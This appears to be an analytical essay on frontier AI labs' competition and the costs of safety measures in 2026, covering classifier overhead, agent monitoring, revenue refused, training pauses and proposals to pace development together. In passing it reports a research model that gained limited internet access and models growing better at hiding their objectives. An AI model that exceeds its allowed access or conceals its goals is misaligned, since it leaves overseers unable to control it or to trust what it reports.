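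Biologists usually can't see how far a competing team has got, so they have to guess how long they can safely wait. AI labs can at least see each other's releases, which makes the mutual monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh's models more feasible for them.

### Whether rivals speed up new products

Computer chips became obsolete quickly too, with processor performance doubling about every seven quarters between 1993 and 2004. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) used 48 quarters of data on Intel and AMD, which made nearly all PC processors. It estimated what buyers wanted and how effectively each company turned research spending into faster chips, then simulated the market without AMD.

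Without competitors, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 percent faster, but its prices would have been 50 percent higher, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off. Intel would have had to keep innovating because processors last for years, and 82 percent of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine. To sell a new chip, Intel had to make it much better than the one the customer already owned.

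An AI lab differs because customers pay each time they use a model, so a lab without rivals could keep charging for its old one. Goettler and Gordon also found that the result reverses if new buyers arrive fast enough, or if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The AI market of 2026 seems closer to both conditions, so competition probably speeds up labs more than it did Intel. Not all of their simulations support this, though, since innovation fell more with two companies than with one when chips wore out faster.

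Established companies can also have a reason to delay new products. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) found that established makers of hard disk drives were slower than new entrants to adopt a new generation of drives between 1981 and 1998. Fear of losing sales of their own older drives explained at least 51 percent of the delay. A lab's new model also takes customers from its old one, but a lab has less to protect by waiting than a disk-drive maker did, because rivals would soon take much of that business anyway.

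Having some competition may matter more than the number of rivals. Igami's later study of disk-drive mergers, which reduced a dozen companies to three, found that beyond a certain point further rivals made little difference to innovation. In Gan's model of an AI race, by contrast, the race slows considerably when three labs become two. The labs in the model risk a shared catastrophe, unlike makers of chips and disk drives. If real labs give little weight to that danger, the loss of one competitor might barely change their pace.

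## What labs spend on safety and when they slow down

To reduce a shared danger, a lab can put staff and computing power into safety research and testing, run safeguards that make each answer more expensive, give up revenue, or slow down. No leading lab publishes the total cost of any of these, so outsiders have to estimate it from announcements and occasional remarks.

### Research and testing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20 percent of the computing it had secured so far to this work over four years. This is the best-known figure for a lab's spending on safety. Less than a year later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing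 about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered only computing secured by mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI used one unit of computing in the first year and tripled its use every year, for a total of 40 units over four years. Setting aside a fifth of the first year's amount in each of those years would take 0.8 units, or 2 percent of the total. The share would have been higher if "secured" included capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

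No leading lab publishes a current figure for its safety research, in dollars or as a share of its computing power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but that phrase could mean 10 percent or 40 percent.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. At OpenAI's average cost per employee in 2025, including benefits and stock, 100 people would cost about $215 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic was already paying these staff. It loses more by giving up their work on more capable models. That loss could be substantial, because several of them are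 senior leaders, but nobody has put a figure on it.

A published safety budget would also be hard to interpret. Much safety work is alignment, which Nolan describes as covering both how well a model follows its users' intentions and how well it respects human values. Customers pay for the first anyway, so a lab could call the same project safety research or product development, depending on its audience.

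### Safeguards on each request

One important safeguard, the classifier, has become much cheaper to run. A classifier is a model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested classifiers aimed mainly at questions about chemical and biological weapons. They cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's restrictions from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but raised the computing needed to serve the model by 23.7 percent.

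In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor to its earlier safety classifier system that added only about 1 percent to the cost of serving a model, compared with 23.7 percent for the earlier system. The new system screens every conversation with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. Adding 23.7 percent to that would be almost $570 million, while adding 1 percent would be $24 million.

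The low figure doesn't mean that the problem of misuse is solved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. Blocking a wider range of dangerous requests may well add more than 1 percent in overhead, and Anthropic has not published the overhead of all the safeguards it now runs.

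Labs also monitor what their models do when they work as agents. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding this monitoring so that it could raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* both report that the monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20 percent of what is used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a separate commitment to devote 20 percent of the company's whole computing supply to research.

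OpenAI hasn't said how much computing the monitored models use, so outsiders can't convert the 20 percent into dollars. If the models used $1 billion of computing a year, monitoring them would cost $200 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the expense directly to customers. The article describes the overhead as arising during development. If so, monitoring mostly adds to the development cost that a model's revenue has to cover and doesn't change its gross margin.

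### Revenue refused

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic earned this money, so the estimate doesn't measure revenue lost by enforcing the rules. The company did warn investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate also covers breaches of commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so not all of it relates to safety.

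The percentage might overstate the cost of banning these customers. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in the third quarter that it rented more at high prices. Had it turned a customer away then, it could have sold that capacity to someone else or rented less. Refusing customers therefore costs a lab less during a boom, even though waiting costs it more.

A few figures are available for revenue that Anthropic refused. In February 2026, Amodei said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the amount was $300 million, it would be just under 1 percent of revenue for the first nine months of the year. Amodei's reason was national security as much as the safety of the models, and no outsider has checked the amount.

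Anthropic also lost business with the US government. It had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. That indirect loss could exceed the value of the defence contract, but Anthropic has given no figure for it.

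Moonshot gave up some capability to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This kind of safeguard is especially useful for a lab that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier, but restoring missing knowledge takes further training. The loss was small compared with the gain over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33 percent. Moonshot hasn't said whether it lost any customers because of the change.

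### Comparing the four costs

These costs can be compared using the hypothetical model from earlier, which has $2 billion of revenue and a lifecycle profit of $0.2 billion. The research figure is arbitrary because no lab discloses a real one. The cost of waiting comes from the earlier price-of-delay calculation.

| Safety measure | Cost, billions of dollars | Lifecycle profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
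| Research equal to 5% of development cost | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Classifiers with 23.7% overhead | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Classifiers with 1% overhead | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Refusing customers who supply 6% of revenue | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Holding the finished model back for four weeks, alone | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The original classifiers would have cost almost the whole profit, so a lab with thin margins had a strong reason to avoid them until engineers made them cheaper. Engineering cannot reduce the cost of a month's delay in the same way. The estimated cost of waiting assumes that customers switch as easily as they do on OpenRouter. If they leave at a quarter of that speed, a four-week delay costs about $60 million, roughly as much as refusing to serve the rule-breakers.

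### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on safety grounds several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports the first, a small case in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI used the failures to design new tests.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. After the pause, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of development in response to safety concerns.

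OpenAI gave two main reasons. One was a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The other was that an unreleased model called Astra had reached or might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level until it had worked out further protections.

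OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It has since trained its frontier models without a live internet connection.

No published figure shows how much the pauses cost OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was almost triple the figure a year earlier, but most of it came from models already on sale, which the pauses did not affect. Its run-rate figure fell by $20 billion soon after the September pause only because the company had changed how it counted sales through partners. Astra still reached customers, and Mowshowitz cites its quality as one reason Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. OpenAI might have done even better without the pauses. Any loss may also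 appear much later, if a model that would have been ready in the spring arrives in the summer.

Anthropic did not pause in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

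Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale. It is therefore cheaper at first than holding back a finished model. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. They had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't regard this delay as a disaster, and it is not good evidence that they like delays in general.

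These cases are a weak first test of whether labs slow down when they can afford to. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had ample cash. OpenAI paused twice in a quarter of heavy losses, so a lab doesn't need profits to stop. But OpenAI had specific problems to fix and paused only briefly, while Anthropic chose a longer delay without an incident. Having money may make voluntary caution easier, but other differences between the labs could explain the contrast just as well.

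### What a lab may do if its rivals go ahead

Each lab has published a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the protections it will put in place for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for the possibility that a rival won't do the same.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

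In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet Californian and European law, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to its scope section, the new document covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases. The Preparedness Framework therefore matters more for decisions about unreleased models like Astra. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, so the clause about rivals may change.

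Anthropic has moved further from a promise to act alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment.

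According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety commitment with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. *TIME* reported that the company still promised to delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A lab level with its rivals would not meet the first condition.

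Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Economists' models of races support part of this argument, because one lab achieves much less by slowing down alone than all the labs would by slowing down together.

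Clauses like these can also weaken everyone's safeguards step by step. Suppose three labs each require ten safety tests before a release, and one drops to five. A second lab could then drop to six and still honour a promise to be more protective than its rival. Each cut looks reasonable on its own, but together they reduce the total from 30 tests to 21, and the third lab can now point to two competitors with lower standards. OpenAI's conditions make this weakening slower and more visible, but they only work if labs can tell what safeguards their rivals use, and much of that is secret.

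In August OpenAI paused, following its commitment to do so at a defined level of danger. Anthropic had been the first to make such a commitment but no longer had one, and it carried on. Three months later Anthropic delayed its next model, although no rule required it to. Written commitments therefore don't fully predict what a lab will do, but outsiders can't hold a lab to a voluntary delay.

### What Anthropic told investors

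About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus list risks to the business, and the company warns there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that badly behaved models could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

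Mowshowitz nonetheless finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate. As The State of AI points out, risk factors are legal statements to prospective shareholders. A company can be sued for leaving out a danger and loses little by including one. A long list of risks therefore shows what the company's lawyers consider possible, but very little about how much revenue its managers would give up to prevent it.

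In Mowshowitz's reading of the passages on competition, Anthropic tells investors that it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but that slowing the frontier must be an industry-wide effort. Anthropic did delay a model alone five weeks later, though only by six weeks. An investor reading those passages in October could reasonably have concluded that it would not.

Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh shareholders' returns against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty makes it easier to defend an expensive delay to shareholders, but it doesn't specify when the company must accept one. Before the share sale, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for signs that safeguards could slow releases or limit sales of the most capable models. By the end of November, Anthropic had told investors that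 safeguards were slowing releases and limiting sales of those models.

### Proposals to slow down together

If each lab loses about a fifth as much by waiting with the others as by waiting alone, labs have a commercial reason to ask for a common rule. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted these tools to exist before anyone had to use them. According to Axios, the companies themselves also joined the letter.

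Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that the labs should already be slowing the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts:

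- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block both training and release.
- Evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A lab would wait before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
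- Regulators would stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

Unlike a delayed release, the fourth part would apparently let a lab keep selling its new model during the waiting period, so it would slow the lab's research without directly reducing its revenue. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day version, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. A gap remains if a rival can buy access to the model and use it for research on the first day.

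Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would like to stop training new models entirely.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders made their own call for shared limits the same day. The sharpest criticism came from David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, who called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big lab with one family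 of models can absorb, but that they would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens small labs more. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a lab with MiniMax's 2025 revenue of about $70 million would pay roughly 70 percent. But a law limited to the frontier would exempt nearly all the small models Sacks had in mind. His objection is much stronger for a young lab that is trying to reach the frontier and would face the full cost before it had much revenue. Exempting smaller models has a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and alter.

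A lab's call for a law that binds every lab is weak evidence of its motives, because a lab that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for one, and so would a lab that wanted to keep newcomers out. The details of the proposal are more informative. Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd request from a company that only wants to protect its position. But he also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

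Sacks had argued in September that labs should slow down voluntarily, and that liability for harmful products should discipline them instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability avoids most of the fixed cost of approvals and suits harms that a court can trace and measure. It is much weaker against a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover one, and a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. Once damages exceed what a lab can pay, liability gives it no further reason to prevent a larger disaster.

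### Whether safety also sells

Competition limits some spending on safety. Kaplan cited it as the reason for dropping a commitment. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned over the same issue. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Amodei agrees that there is a commercial race to the bottom.

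Amodei also thinks that labs can profit from being careful, and his main example is hiring. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but it is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers are so valuable. Coxon's case shows that a reputation for responsibility can also drive people away if they decide the company hasn't lived up to it.

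There is less evidence on how customers respond to safety. Morningstar calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, and a business that lets an agent handle its files has good reason to pay for one that won't delete them. But nobody has published a measurement of how much more customers pay for a safer model, or how many leave after an incident. Anthropic's rapid growth does not prove that customers pay for safety, because its models were also very good at writing code. The Pentagon dispute did not prevent that growth, but it shows that a customer can punish a lab for a safeguard as well as reward it.

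The two accounts probably describe different kinds of safety. Customers benefit when a model follows instructions and keeps their data secure, so a lab can recover some of what it spends on those. They gain little when a lab delays a model to protect other people, and may buy a rival's newer model instead. Labs sometimes make sacrifices for that kind of protection, as Moonshot did when it gave up part of its model's skill at hacking. But Anthropic's waiting period suggests how much competition limits such sacrifices. The company asks lawmakers for a wait of 60 to 90 days and imposes 14 on itself. Part of the gap may be because the legal wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, while the voluntary one applies to any model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.
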